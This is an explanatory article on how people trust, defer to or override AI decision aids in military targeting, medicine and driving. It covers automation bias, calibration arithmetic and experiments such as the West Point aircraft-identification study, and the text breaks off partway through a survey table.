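# Human trust in AI decision support in war and civilian life, and what happens when person and machine disagree

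## What it means for a person and an AI system to disagree

A decision support system is software that gives a person information, a classification or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use these systems to help identify targets, and hospitals use them to help read scans. Many cars have a related kind of automation that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In each case the person and the machine sometimes reach different answers, and somebody has to decide which to act on. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people make that choice, mostly under the heading of trust in automation.

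Suppose an air-defence operator has ten seconds to classify an aircraft. The operator checks the wing taper, wing tips and tail, and judges the aircraft friendly, but the software labels it hostile. The operator can keep the first answer or change it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a task much like this one to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

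A discordance is a case in which the person's own judgement differs from the machine's output. Determining which is right requires the ground truth, the correct answer used to score both the operator and the software. An experimenter has the ground truth from the start, but a crew in combat may learn it only after firing, or may never learn it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, which is the attitude that a system will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the act of following the system's output or leaving the system to act. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but not use it, because there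 is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

The link between how much people say they trust an AI system and what they do with its advice can be fairly loose. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. A survey in which officers or drivers report trusting AI is therefore weak evidence about what any of them would do with only seconds to decide.

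Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, note that trust has no standard definition and that some scholars reject the term because software has no motives and so cannot betray anyone. They count positive expectations of the system's behaviour as trust, whatever one thinks about motives. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses an even thinner definition: confidence that the system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its job. This leaves out the possibility of harm to the person who trusts. The omission matters when comparing war with civilian life, since a driver who trusts a steering aid risks their own safety, while an officer who trusts a targeting aid mostly risks other people's.

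Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust tracks differences in capability, so a user who trusts a system that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions, as when a driver trusts a car's lane keeping but not its braking.

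### The four outcomes of a disagreement

When only two labels are possible and the operator and the software disagree, exactly one of them is right. The operator then either follows the advice or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Operator changes to "hostile" | Operator keeps "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** (the aircraft is hostile) | Right advice followed: the software corrects a mistake | Right advice rejected: a hostile aircraft gets through |
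| **Advice is wrong** (the aircraft is friendly) | Wrong advice followed: the operator gives up a correct answer and may fire on their own side | Wrong advice rejected: the operator's correct answer stands |

With a third label, such as "civilian", the person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong, and the table would no longer cover every case. Papers also use different names for the cells. Kahn and colleagues call rejecting right advice "algorithm aversion" and following wrong advice "automation bias". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls them "incorrect self-reliance" and "over-reliance".

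The table leaves out cases of agreement for a reason. If the operator and the software both answer "hostile", the final answer will almost certainly be "hostile" whether the operator studied the software's output or never glanced at it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. The reliance level is the probability that the final decision $a$ matches the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differed from the person's own:

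$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

The quantity has no meaning when the two recommendations coincide, but not all researchers have excluded such cases. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person counts as over-reliant if they make a mistake, receive the same mistake as advice and stick to it, even though they might have done the same without the machine.

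Applying the stricter definition requires knowing what the person thought before receiving the advice. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 recorded a first answer. For datasets without one, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with others who judged the same cases without it. Records from real use often allow neither method. If a log showed that a unit approved 95 percent of a system's recommendations, the officers could have accepted them blindly or carefully reached the same conclusions themselves.

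### What a switching rate can and cannot reveal

The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of cases in which a person changes an initial answer after seeing advice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines it over all cases and treats it as a measure of behaviour, not of benefit. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a "switch fraction", which divides only by the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. If someone classifies 200 aircraft, disagrees with the software on 40 and changes 20 of those 40 answers, the switching rate is 10 percent and the switch fraction is 50 percent.

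Neither figure shows whether the person changed the answers that were wrong. Suppose the software is right in 30 of those 40 disagreements. Operator A follows it in 15 of the 30 cases where it is right and in 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. Operator B follows it in 20 of the 30 and in none of the 10. Both change 20 answers, but A ends up correct in 20 of the 40 disagreements and B in 30. A would also have been correct in 30 by accepting the software's label every time.

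Two ratios, both calculated only over disagreements, show the difference between operators A and B. Relative AI reliance is the share of right advice that the person follows, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. Operator A scores 50 percent on both, while operator B scores 67 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second. Operator A follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, as would be expected from flipping a coin.

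Guo and colleagues use the same idea to measure losses. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Since A and B follow the software equally often, the gap between them is entirely of the second kind. Telling people how accurate the system is may correct how often they follow it, but does little to help them spot its mistakes.

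In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants were more willing to follow an AI's advice when it came with a more detailed breakdown and explanations, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The share of trials in which they either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8 percent with plain advice to 66.9 percent with the added detail. This share can rise without any improvement in judgement, because the AI was right in 75 percent of trials and following it every time would have scored 75 percent.

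A low switching rate is particularly hard to interpret, because the operator may distrust the software or may just feel sure of the first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a record of unchanged answers cannot separate the two. Confidence clearly matters. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants who were unsure of themselves and faced a confident model switched in 60 percent of trials when they saw only the model's confidence in the single prediction. When they also knew that the model was right 91 percent of the time on predictions of that type, they switched in 89 percent. A person's confidence may be unfounded, and *Knowing About Knowing* warns that overestimating one's own competence can get in the way of appropriate reliance.

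Or the operator may be an expert who is right on 95 percent of aircraft, paired with software that is right on 70 percent. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32 percent of aircraft, and the expert will be right in 89 percent of those disagreements. Without a way to tell when the software is right, the expert should keep every first answer. Yet an expert who does so has a relative AI reliance of zero, having rejected the software's advice even when it was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this kind of scoring outcome-graded and criticizes it for depending on how each piece of advice happened to turn out. Its alternative, strategy-graded reliance, depends on whether the person deferred to whichever of the two could be expected to do better, as this expert did.

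### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from the machine, as when the operator relabels a friendly aircraft as hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. The four-outcome table has no cell for errors of omission, because the machine gave no advice to follow or reject and the person may never have formed their own judgement.

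In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had eighty students perform a simulated flying task that included 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid could be wrong, but they still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

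The aid was 94 percent reliable at announcing events, but the students who used it estimated about 81 percent, so in Lee and See's terms they distrusted it while relying on it too much. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without the aid, so an aid can cause automation bias and still improve overall performance. The same trade-off appears in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6 percent. If the underlying error rate is the same in both situations, such an aid reduces the number of errors as long as it is right more than about six times in ten, though a count of errors ignores how serious each one is.

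Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that the evidence gives reason to follow. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain that others cite that paper as if it had measured how often people use algorithms in general. The title of their own paper, *Algorithm appreciation*, names the opposite tendency. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, concludes that the evidence does not support a simple account of either aversion or appreciation.

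Both terms describe a pattern, which a single case rarely establishes. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually act on one of its mistakes, even without being biased. Skitka's students are a clearer case of bias because they had accurate gauges in front of them.

### Four settings compared

Targeting aids combine images and other sensor data to mark possible enemy or friendly forces, and a person confirms or rejects the result. Diagnostic aids interpret scans and heart traces for a clinician to confirm or reject. Both kinds of aid can mislead people. *Black Box Warning* recounts a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

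Driver-assistance systems help control the car as well as advise the driver. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, explain that at the lower levels of driving automation the human is still the driver, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Disagreement can be physical, as in the example Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) cite in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* of a driver who wants to take a curve along a different line from the one the system is steering. A driverless car, by contrast, has no human on board who is responsible for driving.

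| | Time to decide | When ground truth is known | Who bears the harm | Opponent trying to deceive it? | Did the user choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeting aid** | Seconds in air defence, hours for a planned strike | Often late, sometimes never | People at or near the target; friendly forces | Yes | Rarely; the military issues it |
| **Diagnostic aid** | Usually minutes or longer | Days to years | The patient | Rarely | Usually the hospital did |
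| **Driver assistance** | Seconds or less | Usually at once | Driver, passengers, other road users | Rarely | Partly; it often comes with the car |
| **Driverless car** | The passenger has no driving decision to make | Usually at once | Passengers, other road users | Rarely | Passengers yes, other road users no |

War differs most sharply from civilian life in the columns for ground truth and deception. People calibrate their trust by finding out when the machine was wrong, and an officer who never learns who was in a building cannot do that. An opponent also looks for conditions in which the system fails, so a good record last month may not predict how well the system will perform tomorrow.

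The driverless car fits the table least well. Its passenger receives no advice to accept or reject and gives no first answer to compare with a second, so disagreement with the car cannot be measured as a switching rate. The passenger also usually plays no part when company staff assist the car remotely. A passenger who thinks the car is driving badly can ask it to stop, get out, or decline to ride again. People outside the car can disagree with it too, as when a pedestrian waits at a crossing because the car does not seem to be slowing down.

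## Why disagreements arise and when the human should give way

A person and a machine may disagree because they have different information, they weigh the same information differently, the machine's designers gave it a different goal, or one of them has made a mistake. The cause affects who should give way. An operator who has information the software lacks has a reason to keep to their own judgment, but usually has less reason to do so when a more accurate system has used the same evidence.

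### Different information

*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) reports an experiment for the US Army that tested what happens when the operator can learn something the computer leaves out. Untrained volunteers identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile from five cues, none of them conclusive. The computer used four, and the volunteers had to work out the fifth for themselves. When few aircraft were approaching, every arrangement that gave the volunteers a part did better than the computer deciding alone. When many were approaching, the full benefit remained only if the computer directed the volunteers to the aircraft on which its own cues were least informative.

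This was a small pilot study with a simple computer model. Still, it suggests that overriding a machine is most likely to help when the person has evidence the machine lacks and enough time to use it.

The machine can also have the better information. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a sensor that picks up physiological signs of aggression that a human observer cannot see. A driver may notice a police officer waving traffic through a red light, while the car's radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead better than the driver can.

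### Different weights on the same cues

Two judges with identical information can still disagree about how much each piece counts. Psychologists study this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik introduced in the mid-twentieth century. In the model, people cannot observe the truth directly, so they infer it from cues, such as an aircraft's speed or radar signature. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, defines a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the truth and its utilization as its correlation with the person's judgements. Achievement is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.

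*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* gives the conventional version as two linear equations over the same cues:

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \epsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{i,j} X_j + \epsilon_i$$

Here $Y_e$ is the truth, $Y_i$ is the person's judgement and $X_j$ is the reading on cue $j$. The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ describe how each cue relates to the truth, the weights $\beta_{i,j}$ describe how much the person relies on it, and the last term in each equation is what the cues leave unexplained. If we add an equation for the software, we can compare its weights with the operator's.

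Suppose an aircraft is flying fast towards a ship, but its radar signature resembles an airliner's. Each cue scores +1 if it points to a hostile aircraft and −1 if it points to a friendly one. Each judge multiplies each score by the weight they give that cue, then adds up the results. A positive total means "hostile".

| Cue | Reading | Operator's weight | Software's weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
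| Speed | Fast (+1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Heading | Towards the ship (+1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Radar signature | Like an airliner (−1) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | **+0.6, hostile** | **−0.2, friendly** | **−0.2, friendly** |

The operator and the software agree on every reading but reach opposite answers, because the operator gives most weight to speed and the software gives most weight to the radar signature. Matthews and colleagues suggest averaging the two sets of weights as one possible compromise. Here the averages are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which give a total of +0.2 and the wrong answer, "hostile". Averaging helps when two judges err in opposite directions, but it can make the result worse if one of them is already close to the best weights.

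Another approach is cognitive feedback, which shows operators how they and the machine each weight the cues, and so at least reveals where they differ. Matthews and colleagues trained people on how informative various cues were, then asked them to judge whether a figure in a scene was a threat. Some cues were visible in the scene and others arrived as messages from a human or AI partner. People weighted the cues fairly rationally overall, but they gave some, including signs of aggression, less weight when a partner reported them than when they were visible in the scene.

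### Mistakes and inconsistency

People also apply their own weights unevenly, giving speed more importance on one aircraft than on the next. The lens model equation separates this failing from a poor choice of weights. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, recommend it for analysing what accurate judgement consists of:

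$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$r_a$ is the judge's achievement. $G$ measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones, $R_e$ measures how well the cues can predict the truth, and $R_s$ measures how consistently the judge applies the weights. The final term covers useful knowledge that the linear model misses.

Suppose that this term is zero and that $R_e$ is 0.8. An operator with perfect weights but a consistency of 0.7 reaches an achievement of 0.56, while software that applies the same weights with perfect consistency reaches 0.8. The two will sometimes disagree even though they use the same weights. The gain from consistency is the argument for bootstrapping, which replaces a judge with a linear model. But consistent software with a faulty sensor or mislabelled training data will repeat the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur.

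### Different goals

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, describes a difference in goals between people and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo maximizes its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 90 percent chance of a narrow victory over an 89 percent chance of a substantial one. Human players tend to want a wide margin, partly because it is satisfying and partly because a big lead usually means they will win.

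People and software can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about what to do, because their goals differ. Suppose the operator and the software both estimate a 30 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile. If the software's designers decided that missing a hostile aircraft is four times as bad as firing on a friendly one, the software should answer "hostile" whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the operator thinks firing on a friendly aircraft is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent, so the operator should answer "friendly". Comparing estimates will not settle this dispute, and the software's accuracy gives the operator no reason to defer, because they disagree only about which mistake is worse.

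### How people judge whether to trust a machine

Users can rarely inspect a system's weights or thresholds during a task, so they have to decide how far to trust it on other grounds. Researchers have drawn much of their account of these grounds from studies of trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about trust in organizations, name three qualities that make someone trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it, and integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. A lack of any one of them can undermine trust. For example, an employee may hesitate to admit a mistake to a mentor who is skilled and honest but has no particular attachment to the employee.

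Lee and See map these qualities onto features that a machine can have:

- Performance, which corresponds to ability, is what the system does and how reliably it does it.
- Process, which corresponds to integrity, is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose, which corresponds to benevolence, is why its designers built it and whether the present use matches their intent.

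An officer might trust a targeting aid's performance because it did well on a test range, but doubt its process because the range was in a desert and the fighting is in a city. If the designers built it to find tanks and the unit is using it to find pickup trucks, the officer has reason to doubt its purpose as well. Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of these is more fragile than trust based on several.

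Hoff and Bashir's widely used model sorts the influences on trust by source. Michael Mayer of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (not the Mayer cited above) applies it to the armed forces in *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023). Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the operator's confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from the system's reputation and from experience of using it. Mayer adds that people often expect a machine to work perfectly at first, and after seeing errors they tend to trust it less than it deserves.

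Being trusting does not necessarily make someone careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

### Disputes with a tool and disputes with a teammate

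In July 2026, Matthews and colleagues published a theory that combines these accounts of trust with research on conflict in human teams. They propose that how a dispute unfolds depends on whether the user sees the AI as an advanced tool or as something like a human teammate.

With a tool, the only kind of trust involved is trust in its performance. People expect it to do its job with few errors, not to have social skills. If they disagree with it, the dispute is technical, about which method to use or how much weight to give a cue. They can resolve the dispute by examining the evidence, and designers can help by making the system's data and reasoning visible.

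People who see the machine as a teammate also attribute intentions to it. They may feel that it is being obstructive or taking over a decision that is theirs to make. Person and machine may also disagree about what is happening, for instance whether an enemy is preparing to attack or to withdraw, and averaging two incompatible accounts makes no sense. Matthews and colleagues expect these disputes to need the methods that work between coworkers, such as taking the other side's perspective and avoiding blame. The user must also trust the system's sincerity.

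Some evidence suggests that people judge machines in this personal way. In a study cited by Matthews and colleagues, delivery drivers rated AI managers as less benevolent than human managers, and this lowered their trust beyond the effect of how they rated the managers' ability and integrity. In an air traffic control simulation, people were more likely to accept recommendations from artificial agents that were more humanlike and had a lower rank.

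In their own research, Matthews and colleagues had participants assess street scenes for threats alongside a robot in an immersive simulation. The robot disagreed with them most of the time. Some participants could question the robot about its reasons, and some also heard it "thinking aloud". The researchers expected both features to increase trust and willingness to compromise, but both did worse than a single message about the robot's reasoning or a statement of its good intentions. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the talking made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, while participants who didn't hear it saw the robot as a fallible tool and made allowances for its mistakes.

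That explanation came after the result, and there are simpler ones. A robot that always disagrees may become more irritating the more it talks, or its reasons may have been unconvincing. Thinking aloud has had good effects in other studies, where people cooperated with a physical robot and there was little conflict.

Support for the underlying distinction is also indirect. In a questionnaire about security robots, people's trust in robots that analyse chemical traces was partly separate from their trust in robots that look for aggressive posture. This could mean that people have two mental models, or equally that they think machines are better at chemistry than at reading people. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary. They note that no standard scale separates the two kinds of trust and that people have limited awareness of their own mental models.

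If the theory is right, military users will mostly have technical disagreements with a label on a radar screen, but they may have personal ones with a conversational assistant on a commander's staff. More explanation could then make matters worse. Designers would have to decide early how they want users to think of the system, or let users choose the style that suits them.

### How often the machine has to be right

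A dispute can end amicably with the wrong side giving way. Deferring to the machine improves results only if the machine is right more often than the human when they disagree. Suppose an operator and a piece of software each give aircraft one of two labels, the operator is right 80 percent of the time and the software 90 percent, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 aircraft. The software will be right on 18 of those (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) and the operator on 8 (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), so the software is right in 69 percent of disagreements. A quicker method is to divide the software's odds of being right, 9 to 1, by the operator's, 4 to 1, which gives odds of 9 to 4 in the software's favour.

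On another 72 aircraft both are right, and on the remaining 2 both are wrong. If the operator picks the right side in a share $q$ of the disagreements, the accuracy of the pair is:

$$0.72 + 0.26q$$

The software alone scores 90 percent, so the pair does better only if $q$ is above 69 percent. Tossing a coin in every disagreement would give 85 percent, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the software alone. Settling every disagreement correctly would give 98 percent, the most the pair could achieve.

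To settle more than 69 percent of disagreements correctly, the operator needs some way to tell when to overrule the software, and confidence is one possibility. Suppose the operator feels sure on half of the aircraft and is right on 95 percent of those, and feels unsure on the other half and is right on 65 percent. The average is still 80 percent. If the software is right 90 percent of the time on both halves, the operator should keep the first answer when sure and defer when unsure. This settles 79 percent of disagreements correctly and raises the pair's accuracy to 92.5 percent. It works only if the operator's confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and only experiments can show whether real pairs beat the better partner.

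### What happens when both make the same mistakes

The assumption that a person and a machine make errors independently is often false. A decoy that fools the software's camera may also fool a person looking at the same video. Mayer points out that AI already shapes what operators see, for example by merging sensor data into a single picture of the battlefield, and that they may not notice its influence. If that picture is wrong, it can mislead both the operator and any targeting software that uses it.

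The next table keeps the operator at 80 percent and the software at 90 percent, and changes only how often both are wrong about the same aircraft.

| Both wrong | Disagreements | Software right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree | Best possible accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 3% | 98% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 6% | 95% |
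| 8% | 14% | 86% | 9% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 11% | 90% |

As shared errors increase, disagreements become rarer and the case for deferring to the software becomes stronger. In the last row, the software is wrong only when the operator is wrong too, so overriding it can never help. Agreement also becomes less reliable, because an answer both agree on is wrong about 3 percent of the time when their errors are independent but 11 percent of the time in the last row. A human check is therefore most useful when the person has a separate source of information, as the volunteers did in the study by Chinnis and colleagues.

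The software's accuracy can also change. If an opponent's new camouflage lowers it from 90 to 70 percent while the operator's stays at 80 percent, the operator will be right in 63 percent of disagreements (again assuming independent errors) and should stop deferring. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows such changes.

### When real targets are rare

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 90 percent of the hostile objects and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the harmless ones. On average it produces 9 real alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are real. The system is right about 95 percent of all objects, but a crew that ignored it and called every object harmless would be right about 99 percent.

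A crew that rejected most of these alarms could look averse to algorithms and still be behaving sensibly, depending on which alarms it rejected and how harmful each kind of error is. There are 5.5 false alarms for every real one, so acting on every alarm makes sense only if missing a hostile object is more than 5.5 times as bad as acting against a harmless one. That condition is easy to meet if acting means taking a second look, but it may not be met if acting means opening fire.

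A second check is very informative if it is independent. Suppose the operator, like the system, detects 90 percent of hostile objects and wrongly suspects 5 percent of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is real then rises from 15 to 77 percent if the operator agrees with it and falls to 2 percent if the operator disagrees. An operator who is no more accurate than the system is therefore right to reject an alarm 98 percent of the time, because so few of the objects were hostile to begin with. The absence of an alarm deserves far more trust than an alarm, since only about 1 in 940 of the objects the system passes over is hostile.

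These figures depend on how common the targets are. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, 95 percent of the same system's alarms would be real. A crew that had learned on quiet patrols to dismiss alarms would then have to start believing them, even though the software had not changed. The same arithmetic applies in medicine, where a test that produces mostly false alarms among healthy people may be quite reliable among patients who already have symptoms.

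### Advice that only looks wrong

These calculations all assume that the person knows roughly how reliable the machine is on the kind of case at hand. Simpson is concerned with advice whose reliability is especially hard to judge. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a 37th move that it estimated a human would have chosen 1 time in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion, recalled thinking at the time that it was a bad move, but later commentators decided that it had won the game.

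Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects to see it in AI systems that recommend plans to military commanders. Such a system will often recommend what the commander would have done anyway, or a slight improvement on it. Its biggest advantage is likely to come from plans that no human staff would have proposed, because those are the ones that can throw an enemy off balance. But experts would not propose such plans because they judge them riskier than the alternatives, so a commander may have the least reason to accept the system's most valuable advice.

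Simpson imagines a system that recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send soldiers on foot. The plan looks reckless because tanks are vulnerable to infantry in streets. But the recommendation may be based on intelligence that the town has almost no enemy infantry and that a tank could reach a vital bridge before the enemy finishes fortifying it. If the commander cannot see this reasoning, Simpson thinks they can rely only on how reliable the system is in general. They may lose a decisive advantage if they reject the plan, but accepting it puts a crew in danger for reasons nobody can explain to them.

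Simpson accepts that it helps if the commander has trained with the system and knows its record, but denies that this removes the problem. Exercises do not involve fighting the real enemy, which changes its methods in response to what it meets. Even after a battle, nobody can know how the rejected plan would have turned out.

These points also weaken the analogy with Go. AlphaGo's strength came from a vast amount of practice in a game with fixed rules, where every game ended in a clear win or loss. A later version played 4.9 million games against itself. No military planning system can practise against the actual enemy on anything like that scale, so there is less reason to expect its strange suggestions to be brilliant. Move 37 is also famous because it worked. To judge a strange recommendation, a commander would need to know how many others were mistakes.

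Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are sound. Twenty of the sound ones look wrong to experts, as do 40 of the 50 bad ones. The system is right 95 percent of the time overall, but only 33 percent of the time when its advice looks wrong. A commander who relied on its general reliability, as Simpson suggests, would trust the recommendations that look wrong far too much. The system's record on such recommendations is a better guide, and exercises and simulations could measure it at least roughly. Even at 33 percent, following them might be worthwhile if the gain when the system is right is more than twice the loss when it is wrong.

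The best reply to Simpson is that surprising advice can often be checked. The strange conclusion in the tank example rests on an ordinary factual claim, that there is little enemy infantry in the town. The commander could send a drone to find out. Staff officers could also try to defeat the plan in a wargame, much as US intelligence agencies assign people to argue against a favoured interpretation. People can often recognize a good idea they would not have had themselves. Fan Hui, for example, later explained how move 37 had connected all the stones played before it.

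Simpson answers that the assessments behind a recommendation may be hidden from the commander. Time may also be short, and a plan that depends on reaching a bridge quickly may fail if the commander first spends an hour on reconnaissance. The problem is therefore most serious when a system gives only a recommendation in a fast-moving battle, since a planned operation leaves more time to check.

Simpson also argues that commanders have a duty to follow an AI's advice if their military knows that following it leads to better results. Patients may refuse a treatment they do not understand and accept the risk to themselves, but a commander's refusal puts other people at risk. However, the duty applies only if the military knows that the advice is better. For surprising advice that nobody has time to check, the military would have to rely on the system's record with earlier surprises, which may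 be short and may come from exercises against a different opponent.

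## Experiments on identifying targets with AI advice

Several research groups have tested when people defer to a machine by asking them to tell enemies from friends or civilians with AI advice, and their headline results conflict. In one pair of experiments, participants deferred to a robot in about two-thirds of disagreements or slightly fewer, even though its advice was random. In another study, trainee officers made much the same decisions whether the AI's labels were right, wrong or missing. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the researchers designed the tasks and counted the answers.

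### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which in 2022 tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants learned to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

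They then classified ten more, each with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After each first answer, a "team member" usually gave advice, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and its description mentioned either "extensive testing and training" or testing that was still under way. Whatever the description, the advice was right half the time, at random.

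Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. To test the idea, they gave each participant an "AI background" score from 0 to 1, which combined quiz answers, exposure to news about AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. The predicted switching rate after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the highest score.

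The shape of the results fits the theory, but the theory labels the people who changed their answers 20 percent of the time as averse to AI and those who did so 16 percent of the time as well calibrated, even though the second group changed its answers less often. Only evidence about accuracy could justify those labels. Horowitz and Kahn have some for participants who scored below 60 percent during practice. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

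The downward end of the curve is also based on little data. The published regression coefficients give 16 percent only for a score of 1 on the index, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where they give between 19 and 20 percent, roughly the same as at the start of the curve. The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most people in the sample, knowing more about AI went with changing more answers after its advice. The pattern among people who know a great deal about AI is uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

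Participants who were better at the task were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who identified none correctly. Participants with perfect practice scores also responded somewhat to how the AI was described, switching about 20 percent of the time when it was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing.

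But most participants were poor at the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5. It is hard to call it automation bias when people this close to guessing follow the AI's advice, because they lose little by doing so and have no way of knowing that the advice is also a guess.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

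The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. In a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. By both measures, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

The cadets also switched in more rounds when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent) than when they were told that testing was still going on (4.6 percent). For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a better-tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with the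 accuracy of the advice. The result shows that cadets listen to claims about testing, but not whether they can spot a bad recommendation.

After the task, participants rated their agreement with statements about AI. The table shows net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
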